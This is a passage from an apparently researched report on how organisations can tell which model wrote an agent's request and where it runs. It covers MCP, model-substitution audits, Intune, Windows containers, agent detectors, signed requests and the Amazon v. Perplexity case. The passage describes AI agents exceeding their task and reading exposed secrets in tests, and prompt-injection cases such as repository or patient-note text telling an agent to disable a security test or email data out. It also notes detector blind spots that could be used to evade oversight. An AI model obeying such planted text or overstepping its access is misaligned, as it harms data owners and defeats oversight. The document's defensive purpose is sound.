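The July 2026 version of the protocol made the field optional, which Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* describes as a demotion. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) states that the field is for display, logging and debugging, and that the protocol does not verify it. It advises against relying on the field for security decisions. No other metadata field reserved by the core protocol identifies a model. A vendor could add its own, but the tool server would have to trust the client to fill it in accurately.

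### Detecting a substituted model

Researchers have studied the related problem of how a customer can tell whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. A provider can save money by quietly using a cheaper one.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the provider's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model that the auditor runs. For each prompt, the auditor scores a set of answers from the copy and finds where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. If the ranks bunch together, the provider is probably running a different model. The prompts resemble ordinary use, so it is hard for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and switch to the real model while it lasts. However, the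 method needs a copy of the model, and normally only the developer has a copy of a closed model.

*KBF* (2026) avoids this by using the developer's official service as the reference. The auditor looks for questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, keeps those that the official service answers consistently, and favours those that a cheaper model answers differently. The auditor then puts these questions to the suspect service. Across 16 commercial services from eight model families, the method detected all 155 substitutions that the researchers considered economically relevant. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

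A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. Honest providers also complicate detection when they change a model's answers through settings they don't publish, such as a default prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) distinguishes partial substitution from these settings by the pattern of answers. An unusual setting shifts the whole batch, while partial substitution leaves most answers normal and makes a few very unlike the advertised model's. The researchers report that their test detects low rates of substitution with few queries and outperforms adapted versions of earlier methods, including rank-based ones.

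These methods are improving quickly, but they don't solve the tool server's problem. In all three, the auditor sends prompts to the model and studies the replies. A tool server receives a request to query a table and must immediately decide whether to allow it. It has no set of replies to analyse, and even if the vendor passed an audit last week, that would not establish which model wrote this request.

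### Routing inference through a gateway

Supporters of model rules reply that an organisation can send all its agents' model calls through its own gateway, a server that forwards calls to approved models and rejects the rest. The gateway records which model it called for each step, so nobody has to infer the model from the agent's behaviour. Fred Hutch's policy already allows for something similar, since it permits AI services that the institution hosts itself once they pass a security review and have an approved data-use profile.

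If the organisation runs the model behind the gateway on its own hardware, it can be sure which model answered. If the gateway forwards calls to an outside provider, its operator knows which model was requested but has to rely on the provider to report a substitution like the one from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. The detection methods are useful here because the operator can send test prompts at any time.

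The network must also block direct connections to model providers, so that harnesses can reach them only through the gateway. The tool server needs evidence that a request came from a harness that uses the gateway, such as a credential that the organisation issues only to harnesses it runs. The organisation therefore has to control the harness and its outbound traffic to enforce a model rule, much as it would for a location rule.

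An organisation with that control could use the model rule to give different access to two agents on identical machines in the same data centre, which a location rule can't do. It could let the agent with the more resistant model read outside email and confine the other to internal files. The hospital in the running example can't do this because the vendor operates both the harness and the model. The hospital could name an approved model in the contract and require the vendor to report any change, but its tool server would have no way to check which model was running.

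## Whether a system can tell where an agent is running

A tool server can receive more evidence about where a request came from than about which model wrote it. Every connection has a source address, a company laptop can present a certificate, and a vendor can sign the requests its hosted agents send. But this evidence identifies a machine, a network or a company, so an administrator still has to infer where the agent's harness or model is running. That inference can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

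### Source addresses

A service sends its replies to the source address of the request. That address is hard to fake on a two-way connection, because the replies would go to the faked address instead of the real sender. If the hospital's database receives a query from an internal address, some machine inside the hospital almost certainly opened the connection.

The database can't detect what prompted that machine to act. In the running example, the machine is a tool server acting for a harness in the vendor's cloud, so a rule that trusted internal addresses would admit a hosted agent even if the rule's author wanted to keep hosted agents out.

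A system can just as easily mistake a harness running on a hospital laptop for an outside one, because an analyst working from home may have an outside address. Many offices put all their computers behind one public address, so an outside service can't use the address to tell an agent on one computer from a person on another. A hosted agent's address may belong to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of other customers.

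An organisation can also watch its outgoing connections for traffic to model providers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes what this method misses. The network shows a connection but not the program that opened it, so an unapproved script looks the same as an approved application that uses the same provider. Laptops spend much of their time on other networks, and a model that runs on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic. Most agents also let the user switch to a reseller or relay by changing one setting, which hides the provider's address.

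### Managed devices

A device certificate is better evidence than an address because it shows that the company administers the machine, wherever the machine is. With a compliance record, it also shows that the device passed its most recent checks. Google's BeyondCorp requires both for a laptop connecting from a café.

A device's status does not show whether a person or an agent is using the device. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a local coding agent that runs in the user's own session, so its requests can carry the same account and device status as the user's. In its announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft promises that Windows will "soon" let Entra, the company's identity service, help distinguish agents from users.

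A device check can also pass when the agent runs on a different machine. When a user approves a hosted agent's access to an MCP tool server, the user's browser may be on a managed laptop that passes every check, but the token goes to the client in the vendor's cloud. An authorization server that checks the device only during approval has checked the user's laptop, not the machine where the agent runs.

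A managed device can be outside the organisation's building. For example, Microsoft publishes a security baseline for Cloud PCs that run agents, and these are virtual machines in Microsoft's data centres. A rule that requires a managed device would admit them, which is sensible if the rule is meant to control who administers the machine but wrong if it is meant to control where the data is.

### Microsoft's Intune controls

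A company can also look for agents on its computers and use what it finds to decide what those computers may access. Microsoft released such controls in November 2026 for Intune, its service for managing company devices. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* explains how they work.

The administrator first collects an inventory of applications on company-managed Windows computers. Each application has an identifier, either an installer's product code or the full name of a package from the Windows Store. The administrator adds the identifiers of unwanted applications to a software compliance policy and assigns it to a group of devices or users. If Intune finds one of these applications on a device, it marks the device as noncompliant. A separate system, Conditional Access, can then refuse that device access to company resources.

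Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, describes this as the same chain companies already use to check operating system versions and disk encryption, with installed agents as a new input. Microsoft announced the policy as a way to catch devices "running" unsanctioned agents, but it checks only whether applications are installed.

The same agent may come inside several applications, and the administrator then needs an entry for each application. An application may also contain an agent that the employee never uses.

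Administrators also cannot use the preview to select editor extensions, npm packages (software installed through JavaScript's package manager) or standalone executables. Many coding agents come in these forms. On Canale and Soulis's test computer, Claude Code was present as an editor extension, an npm package and a launcher script, so an administrator would apparently have had nothing to select.

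A match for a forbidden agent blocks the whole device, even while the agent is idle. An employee who installed the agent and forgot about it can lose access to company files, even for unrelated work. Once they uninstall it, they can request an immediate check and get their access back. The administrator can write a message that explains the problem, which should prevent some calls to the help desk.

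Blocking the whole device is crude, but an access system that cannot tell the agent's requests from the employee's cannot refuse only the agent's. Microsoft expects that Entra's ability to tell them apart will let people keep working while the company restricts their agents.

On phones, Intune's app protection policies can limit the copying and saving of work data inside supported AI apps, whether or not the company manages the phone. These policies work only if the app's developer has built in Intune's software.

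### Windows execution containers

Microsoft limits what company-approved agents can do on a machine by running their work in execution containers, inside a boundary that Windows enforces. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported them as generally available on Windows 11 in October. The developer sets a policy declaring which files and network destinations the work needs, and neither the agent nor any code it generates can change that policy.

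*Microsoft Execution Containers* states, "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Microsoft's example is a coding agent that updates a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and may need to read the production server's configuration to see how the site runs. Without a boundary, it might edit the configuration as the fastest way to finish and break the live site. With a boundary, Windows should refuse the edit, whatever the model or its tools try to do.

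Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of isolation. Process isolation suits coding agents that must respond quickly, and GitHub's command-line agent already uses it. Session isolation suits agents that run many long tasks or need their own desktop. It separates the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, so that, for example, the agent cannot type into the user's windows.

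Developers choose the container, and the company's administrator limits what any container may allow. In Intune, the administrator marks folders as denied, read-only or read-write, and decides whether the agent may connect to other programs on the machine or to outside addresses. These limits can apply to one agent or to every known agent that supports containers.

Suppose the ceiling allows a project folder and denies a folder of credentials. When an agent asks Windows for a container, Windows compares the request with the ceiling. It grants a request for the project folder but denies one that includes the credentials folder, and returns enough information for the agent to make a narrower request. Cloudflare's capability ceiling would instead trim the permissions and let the task start.

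The first version covers only process containers and agents that Microsoft's Defender security software can identify, beginning with the command-line agents from GitHub and OpenAI. The ceiling does not apply to a home-made script that does not request a container from Windows. Where it applies, the ceiling is a stronger control than the compliance policy because it limits the agent's actions directly, so nobody has to guess from an installed application what the agent might do.

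A container's boundary exists only on the laptop, so when the hospital's database receives a query from that laptop, it would need some further sign that the query came from inside a container.

### Detecting agents nobody approved

Canale and Soulis tested how well software on a Windows computer can find agents that the company never approved. They sort such agents and their supporting software into nine classes:

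- command-line coding agents
- desktop agents
- editors built around AI
- extensions for ordinary editors
- programs that run models locally
- browsers with agents
- frameworks for building agents
- home-made agents
- infrastructure such as MCP servers

They then describe six layers of evidence that these can leave: the software's identity, its running processes, its network connections, its installation records, its configuration files and Windows' record of which programs have run. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers on the test computer. A short home-made Python script that did much the same things left evidence in two: a connection to a model provider and a command shell. The script has no installer or product name, so an inventory of applications would list only Python.

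Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour, such as keeping a connection open and running commands, cannot be enough to identify such a script as an agent. They imagine a "behavioural twin", the same script connected to an ordinary web service instead of a model. Because the observed behaviour of the two is identical, any detector that relies only on behaviour must give both the same answer, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the twin. The argument is sound but narrow, because real agents may differ from real automation in the timing and volume of their traffic, and a better behavioural detector could use those differences.

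Their own program, Agent Detector, therefore starts by comparing the computer's connections with a list of 184 entries for model providers, resellers and related services. If a program is connected to one of these services and has also started a command shell, the detector reports a probable agent. It adds evidence from configuration, installation and history, and shows the user a notice to acknowledge. It never blocks anything, partly because its designers think blocking would push people towards tools the company cannot see.

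The test set had 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads. Three of the workloads were behavioural twins, five were common developer tasks such as installing packages, and one was a command loop with a setting that had made an earlier version of the detector give a wrong result. Canale and Soulis ran each agent and workload five times on one computer and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. In the table, an agent counts as found if the method detected it in most runs.

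| Method | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Match the names of known programs | 0 | 0 |
| Flag a language runtime, such as Python, with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Flag any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation. On the same computer, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the program that draws the Windows desktop. Agent Detector separately reported all three AI components in the test, pieces of AI software that are not agents by themselves. When the researchers repeated the runs with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents and again raised no false alarms.

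Canale and Soulis warn against relying on the perfect score because they had corrected the detector after seeing some of the same tests, two of the agents appeared in only three of the five runs, and the sample is small. With nine workloads, the actual false-alarm rate could be about one in three even though the test produced no false alarms.

Timing inflates the result more than any other factor. Each test scanned the computer within seconds of the agent starting, but in normal use the detector scans once an hour. Many providers share their network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector identifies them using Windows' temporary record of the domain names it has looked up. Entries in that record expire. In a separate experiment, agents kept a connection open to four such providers for six minutes. The detector could not link any of those connections to a provider after 295 seconds,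 and for OpenAI it lost the link within a minute. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent like this. Anthropic's service doesn't have this problem because Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for it.

An agent that worked in short bursts was also hard to detect; only 15 of 40 scans at random moments found it. It used Anthropic's service, which has a known address, but a known address helps detect an agent only while the connection is open.

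The detector missed three other agents every time. One reached its model through a relay that was not on the list, one ran for only five seconds and ended before the scan, and one ran inside WSL 2, a Linux system within Windows whose processes are not visible from outside. The same applies to other virtual machines and to containers. An administrator can sometimes block an environment that a detector cannot inspect. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* that Intune can now disable a related feature, WSL containers, or restrict where their software comes from, although this is not the same as controlling an ordinary Linux installation like the one in the test.

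Inventories and histories can also suggest that an agent is present or in use when it is not. Agent Detector once reported leftovers of a GitHub agent that was not installed, because another GitHub product had begun to use the same folder. With administrator rights, it also found two agent services from Anthropic and OpenAI that run in the background whether or not anyone is using them. An "active" agent on a computer may therefore be unrelated to the request a database has just received.

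### Connections from the same machine

Programs on one computer often talk to each other through its loopback address, usually written "localhost", which other machines cannot reach directly. A developer may reasonably think that a request to this address must come from the user, and so not require a password.

A request from the same machine proves only that some program on that machine opened the connection. On a laptop, that could be another application or a web browser sending the request for an outside website. On a shared cluster, it could be another user's program on the same login node. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that other processes may be able to access a local tool server, and that a malicious web page may be able to reach one running on localhost without adequate protection.

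The guidance recommends that local servers use stdio, which limits access to the client that launched them. A server that uses HTTP should restrict access, for example by requiring an authorization token or using an interprocess channel protected by the operating system. Servers should still follow the protocol's advice to accept connections only from the same machine. This keeps other machines from connecting directly, but it doesn't identify the caller.

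Inferring where an agent is running from the source address of its connection can fail completely after the owner makes a routine network change. Owners often put a service behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet, handles encryption and forwards the requests. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the service, every forwarded request arrives from the loopback address and appears local, even if the sender is in another country.

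OpenClaw reportedly had this problem in early 2026. Its gateway, the program through which users control the agent, trusted local connections, and reportedly mistook outside connections for local ones when it ran behind a reverse proxy. An owner who set up this common kind of proxy would have unknowingly removed the only check on who could give the agent orders. A proxy can pass on the original address in a separate field, but the service must accept that field only from a trusted proxy, because anyone else could write it too. Requiring a credential on every connection avoids the problem.

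### Signed requests from hosted agents

A vendor that hosts agents can identify them to outside services by signing each request with a private key. The receiving service checks the signature with the matching public key, which the vendor publishes. An internet standard, RFC 9421, defines how to sign chosen parts of a web request, and OpenAI has used it for ChatGPT's agent. The signature provides the proof of origin that MCP's clientInfo field lacks.

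A valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's key approved the signed parts of the request. If the vendor protects its key, the signature is good evidence that the request came through the vendor's service, and it remains valid when the vendor moves work to machines with new addresses. But the vendor may use the same key in several countries, so the signature doesn't show where the agent is running. Anthropic and Cursor also allow an agent's tools to run on a customer's own machines, and requests sent from there may never pass through the vendor's signing system.

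The signature may not identify the customer either. The hospital's analyst and a stranger with an ordinary subscription could both send requests signed with the same key, so the hospital would also need a token showing who authorised the access. The signature also protects only the parts of the request that the vendor chose to sign. If these do not include a fingerprint of the request's contents, someone could change the contents on the way without invalidating the signature.

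A system can learn very little from a missing or invalid signature. The request could come from a person, a local agent, or a hosted agent whose vendor does not sign requests. It could also come from a hosted agent whose vendor does sign them, if a proxy altered a signed part of the request and invalidated the signature.

### Matching the sign to the decision

Each sign is good enough for some decisions, provided the organisation does not ask it to settle a different one.

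| Decision | What suffices | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse direct connections from the internet to an internal service | Source address | Which program inside made the request, and for whom |
| Refuse sign-ins from privately owned computers | Managed-device status | Whether a person or an agent is acting, and where the token goes next |
| Find and remove a known product | Software inventory | Extensions, scripts and other agents without an application entry |
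| Look for home-made agents | Repeated scans or continuous monitoring of the computer | Agents in virtual machines, behind unknown relays or in a cloud |
| Let a program command a local tool server | A private stdio connection or a token | Whether hostile text has misled the agent |
| Apply special limits to one vendor's hosted agents | The vendor's signature, as long as unsigned requests get no more access | Which customer the agent serves, and where its parts run |

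No sign in the table shows the receiving service where the model runs, even if the organisation's own gateway has a record of it.

The signs also make some location rules much easier to enforce than others. If the hospital forbids hosted agents from reading the patient table, its tool server has to recognise every hosted agent, including those that don't sign their requests and those that work through another machine inside the network. If the hospital instead admits only agents in its own managed workspace, the tool server can require a credential that a proxy adds to requests from that workspace, and refuse everything else without having to identify it.

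This second rule depends on how well the hospital controls the credential. If an employee can copy it to a laptop, the tool server will also accept requests from the laptop. If users can install their own harness in the workspace, as they can at USC, the hospital also has to restrict the software there or require attestation.

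## Whether an agent on a user's own computer counts as the user

An agent on an employee's laptop seldom needs a copied credential, because it normally starts with all of the employee's access. Many systems don't distinguish the agent from the employee. People who give local agents more access than hosted ones often assume, without saying so, that a local agent is only the employee working through another program and so needs no permission of its own.

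### How a local agent gets its user's authority

Most desktop computers assign permissions to accounts. When the hospital's analyst logs in and opens an agent, the operating system runs the harness under the analyst's account, along with anything the harness starts, including tool servers and commands the model has written. If one of these programs tries to open a file, the system checks whether the analyst has permission to open it, but not whether the analyst asked the program to do so.

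Android is stricter. Huang and colleagues point out that the operating system itself controls access to the camera, microphone and location, and notifies the user when an app tries to use them. MCP's tool servers have no common layer like this, so each server's developer has to decide what to check.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has different rules for local and remote connections. Its authorization specification recommends, but does not require, that a server using HTTP follow the OAuth procedure and that a local stdio server skip it and "retrieve credentials from the environment". The environment is the set of named values that a program receives from whatever started it, and it often includes passwords and API keys.

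Over HTTP, a client needs its own client ID before it can request a token, so the authorization server can record both which application requested access and which user approved it. If the agent tries something outside the token's scopes, the tool server should refuse and list the scopes required, and the client can then request a token with those scopes. The protocol provides none of this for a stdio server, which uses whatever credentials are in its environment.

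This made sense when MCP connected one desktop application to a server on the same machine, and the user had chosen and started both. A browser login between them would have been a nuisance and added little protection, since other programs under the same account could often have read the stored token. A text editor also gets its user's full authority, and few people worry about it.

The design assumes that a program does roughly what its user wants. A text editor could delete every file the user owns, but its developer wrote the code that controls when it deletes something, and the user picks the file. In an agent, the model chooses which files to open during the task, and something it has just read can change that choice. The design also assumes that a server has only one caller, and that a program needs roughly the same permissions as its user.

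The stdio rule doesn't require anyone to give an agent its user's credentials. An administrator could launch the server with an environment that contains only one password with limited access. But someone has to set that up, and an agent started from an ordinary session can usually use the user's ordinary credentials.

### The case for treating them as one

One view is that an agent on a user's own computer counts as the user, because the user installed it, tells it what to do and holds the credentials it uses. On this view, the agent is a tool like a spreadsheet macro, and there is no more reason to ask whether it may read a file than whether a macro may. If an analyst could copy rows of data by hand, a rule against letting the agent read them mainly wastes the analyst's time.

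Treating the agent as the user is also simple to administer, because the hospital doesn't have to create, review and retire an identity for every agent on every laptop. The agent can never access more than its user can, and a named person is always accountable for what it does.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A US appeals court accepted a version of this argument in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI Assistant. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Assistant shops on Amazon by taking screenshots of the page and sending them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for it to carry out in the browser. The Assistant therefore acts on the user's computer, but its decisions are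 made on Perplexity's servers. Sriram and Nair (2025) reported for Reuters that Perplexity said users' credentials stay on their own devices.

Amazon's main objection was that it could not tell the Assistant from a customer. Its November 2025 complaint, which the blog Educated Guesswork quotes, alleges that Perplexity made the Assistant's activity look as though it came from Google Chrome, although Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint also alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it. In a letter the month before it sued, Amazon (2025) also objected that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method for Amazon's customers.

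Perplexity answered that only its users had accessed Amazon. It argued that no Perplexity computer had ever contacted Amazon's servers, and that any intent to enter password-protected pages, such as the checkout, belonged to the user who gave the instruction. In public, the company said that people had a right to choose their own assistants and that Amazon was protecting its advertising business.

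The legal dispute concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which prohibits unauthorized access to protected computers. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California sided with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a company kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. On this reasoning, a user's permission does not replace the website's. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused it while Perplexity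 appealed.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The court found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. It also held that the user had gained access with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not gain access merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Nor could the Assistant be the one gaining access, because the court considered it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it may be (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

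The court also worried that if Perplexity had violated the CFAA by accessing Amazon, users who helped it might have committed a crime. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, so courts should resolve its ambiguities against liability.

The browser's location was central to this result because the court gave more weight to which machine opened the connection than to which one directed the Assistant. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were hardly passive, since they directed the Assistant inside customers' accounts, and that is a fair description of how Comet works. If Perplexity had run the same browser on its own servers, the court's first question would have had a different answer, even with the same model making the same purchases. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies that make agents to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the websites their agents use.

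The judges also limited the ruling to "access" under the CFAA, on the facts before them. They applied the same reasoning to a similar California law, but did not decide what a service must let a user's agent do. In a footnote, they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

That footnote suggests a drawback of treating the agent as the user. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's customers. If the customer counts as the one who accessed Amazon, the customer may also have broken Amazon's terms, even though Perplexity's servers determined each step.

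Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August (FindLaw, 2026), but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how those servers interact with Amazon's, because the ruling rests on the court's understanding of that interaction.

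The user's control over a local agent is also in dispute. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) describes a suit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. A user who installed the agent and holds the credentials may still not know what it reads.

### Hostile text, speed and logs

The comparison with a spreadsheet macro fails because an agent, unlike a macro, may well take instructions from the data it reads. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug. A file in the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The developer may have permission to do both, so if the agent counts as the developer, there is no basis for blocking either action. OpenAI would let the agent propose a fix but not merge it, and would have the repository's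 own rules block the unsafe changes, so the agent would have less authority than the developer.

People fall for hostile text too, and a criminal who tricks an employee gets the employee's full access. Defenders of a shared identity could fairly say that organisations tolerate this risk. But the hospital can give an agent only the permissions one task requires, which it can do only if its systems treat the agent as a separate principal. Taking away most of an analyst's permissions would stop the analyst's work.

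Agents work so much faster than people that a person's permissions are a poor guide to what an agent should have. Organisations often give staff broad access because each person will use only a little of it. Suppose an analyst may read 200,000 patient records and normally opens 30 a day. An agent with the same permission could copy all of them before the analyst had finished reading its first message. A related problem, according to OpenAI, is that an agent may find a way to continue when it meets something unexpected. An employee who notices something odd about an invoice can stop and ask, and conventional software stops when the input falls outside its rules.

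The third problem is that the logs may not show how the data came to be read. If the agent uses the analyst's account, the database records that the analyst read the table. Investigators may be unable to tell whether the analyst read it by hand, asked the agent to read it, or asked for something else and the agent was misled into reading it. The analyst has as much reason as the hospital to want a record that distinguishes these cases.

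These problems are good reasons to give an agent the separate identity that OpenAI calls for. The company's guide bases that identity on the agent's software, the running program, the task, and often the client and session. When a person starts a task, the system can create a token tied to that person and the running agent. The agent exchanges that token for short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. The log can then connect the person to the agent, the task, the action and its result.

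A user is still responsible for an agent that has its own identity. OpenAI holds the person or organisation that deployed the agent responsible for the outcome, whichever identity the agent used. The agent and user therefore don't need to share an account for somebody to answer for what the agent does. That need for accountability is the best argument for treating them as one. The convenience argument is harder to dismiss, because someone has to define and maintain the separate identities.

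### Tool servers that cannot tell callers apart

When a tool server treats every request as coming from its user, other programs can use the user's permission without stealing a password. Huang and colleagues call this caller identity confusion. After the user approves access once, the server keeps the authorization and accepts later calls from any program that can reach it.

To find out how common this is, the researchers took 6,137 MCP servers, written in Python and JavaScript, from public collections. They built a tool that traces each server's code from the point where it begins to carry out a call to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a check on the caller along the way. Where the code contained a check but might not apply it to every call, they ran the server on their own equipment and sent it calls to see whether they succeeded. They did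 not test anyone's live service.

The researchers used this method to find that 46.4% of servers had insecure authorization. In their evaluation, the part of the tool that detects authorization caught just over 90% of the cases it should have, with a false-positive rate below 5%. The exact share of insecure servers is less certain than those rates suggest, because the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 3,160 insecure cases out of 5,714, or about 55%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

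The figure also needs careful interpretation because it describes what the code would permit. The researchers did not send a stranger's request to each server and count how many accepted it. Their collection included both local and remote servers, but they did not report the two separately. For the live tests, they put every server behind the same proxy, which hides whether a server normally runs as a local subprocess or as a web service.

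That omission matters for agents on a user's own computer. A stdio server that takes a password from its environment and does not authenticate callers follows MCP's advice, and normally only the client that launched it can send it anything. The study could still class it as insecure. The same code becomes dangerous when someone puts it on a network, where anyone who can connect gets the owner's access. The risk of a local HTTP server is somewhere between the two, since a connection from the same machine does not identify the program that made it.

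The 46.4% is therefore better evidence of how developers write servers than of how many local servers an attacker could exploit today. It suggests that many developers assume there will only ever be one trusted caller, and that their code often has nothing to protect the owner if this stops being true. Popular projects have this problem too. In a separate look at 87 MCP projects with more than a thousand GitHub stars each, the researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

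Some of the servers in the study log in to services such as Slack once, with a powerful token, and use it for every later call. Slack then receives only valid requests from a legitimate account. The tool server's failure to distinguish between callers therefore affects Slack too, even though Slack's own checks are working correctly.

Huang and colleagues recommend that a server tie its authorization to a particular caller when a session begins, and check every later call against that session. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server following the current version would have to check the caller on each request, which it could do over HTTP with the token. A sandbox around the server would limit the damage from a wrongly accepted call, but the server still couldn't tell its callers apart.

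### The analyst's agent, moved to the laptop

Suppose the hospital's analyst now runs the whole agent, including a model small enough to fit, on a hospital laptop. No vendor receives the patient rows, and every rule that favours local agents would allow this one. The analyst again asks for a summary of the restricted table.

The hospital could let the agent run under the analyst's account, or it could create a second account on the laptop for the agent, with its own database login and network rules. The tool server is a stdio server in both cases.

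| What the agent might reach | Under the analyst's account | Under its own narrower identity |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted patient table | Every row and column the analyst can read | Only the columns the summary needs |
| Other tables | All those the analyst can read | None |
| Changes to records | Any the analyst can make | None |
| Files on the laptop | All the analyst's files | One project folder |
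| Email and saved logins | The analyst's mailbox and open sessions | None |
| Outside addresses | Any the laptop can reach | None |
| Name in the database log | The analyst | The agent, with a task number that leads to the analyst |

If a patient's notes contain an instruction to email the table to an outside address, the first agent can comply. The message would leave from the analyst's mailbox, the mail system would record the analyst as the sender, and the database would record the analyst as the reader. The second agent has no mailbox and cannot send data off the laptop. It could still obey an instruction to leave certain patients out of the summary, and the analyst would have to check the result to notice the omission.

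The separate account on the laptop matters as much as the separate database login. If the agent had the limited login but ran under the analyst's account, it might find the analyst's database password in a file and use that instead.

The narrower identity will sometimes delay the agent's work. If the summary turns out to need a second table, the agent has to stop until someone grants access to it. MCP's HTTP procedure gives the tool server a standard way to report which permission is missing, so the hospital might prefer to run an HTTP server on the laptop, with a token for each client. With a stdio server, an administrator would have to change the login's permissions by hand.

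An analyst could also install a second agent and run it under their own account. The database would accept its queries because they would arrive with the analyst's password. To prevent this, the hospital would have to either control which programs run on the laptop, or stop accepting the analyst's personal login for the patient table and require every query to go through an approved tool.

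## What a location rule means when a vendor hosts all or part of the agent

A hospital that cannot control what its analysts install on their laptops could use agents that run in a vendor's cloud, where they cannot open the laptops' files or saved passwords. But the hospital then depends on the vendor for controls it would otherwise run itself, and a rule about agents "inside our network" becomes much harder to interpret.

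With full hosting, the vendor runs everything except the user interface. With split hosting, the customer also runs some of the other parts, usually tool execution.

### What a customer gains and loses with full hosting

Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes a fully hosted sandbox. Each session gets a fresh Linux container and shares no files with other sessions, so a malicious package that an agent installs during one task should not affect the next. The customer can restrict the container's outside connections to a list of addresses. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a similar sandbox that contains no ambient credentials. But its standard lifetime is seven days, so files could remain there between tasks.

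The vendor also updates the harness for every customer at once. Anthropic's harness once had to clear the model's working text periodically, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared the limit of what it could read. Claude Opus 4.5 did not rush, so the workaround became what Anthropic calls overhead. A customer with its own harness would have had to notice the change and remove the workaround itself. The vendor can also deliver security fixes through its hosted harness, without anyone updating hundreds of laptops.

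The customer has less control over some of these changes. One setting in Anthropic's service lets the container reach a list of software repositories that Anthropic maintains and can change. The list includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, which accept uploads as well as downloads. A hospital that turns on the setting to install one package also gives the agent access to those sites.

Moving an agent to the cloud does not narrow its authority. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested an agent driven by GPT-5.1 in four risky situations, ten times each. Without special defences, the agent went beyond its task in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the situation. When its environment contained secrets, it accessed them every time. Goel designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates do not show how often these failures happen in ordinary work. Simple defences,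 such as removing the secrets, substantially reduced the unsafe behaviour.

Goel also describes a hosted agent that serves a whole company with one powerful set of credentials. An employee who cannot open a document can ask the agent to fetch it. Full hosting protects the employee's laptop but doesn't prevent this access to the document.

The customer can no longer monitor the machine. The hospital cannot install its security software on the vendor's servers, and inventories like Intune's do not cover them. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers can export the session record, which shows the agent's actions, to their own monitoring tools. But the vendor's software writes that record, and the hospital has no record of the machine's network traffic to compare it with.

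If the vendor also stores the credentials, the hospital can revoke them at the services that accept them, but it cannot check for itself whether someone has copied them from the vendor's vault.

### The Drift theft and ShadowLeak

Thieves exploited this kind of stored access in August 2025 through Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept business records, and Drift used OAuth tokens to access those accounts. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the thieves used compromised tokens to export large volumes of data from the accounts between 8 and 18 August.

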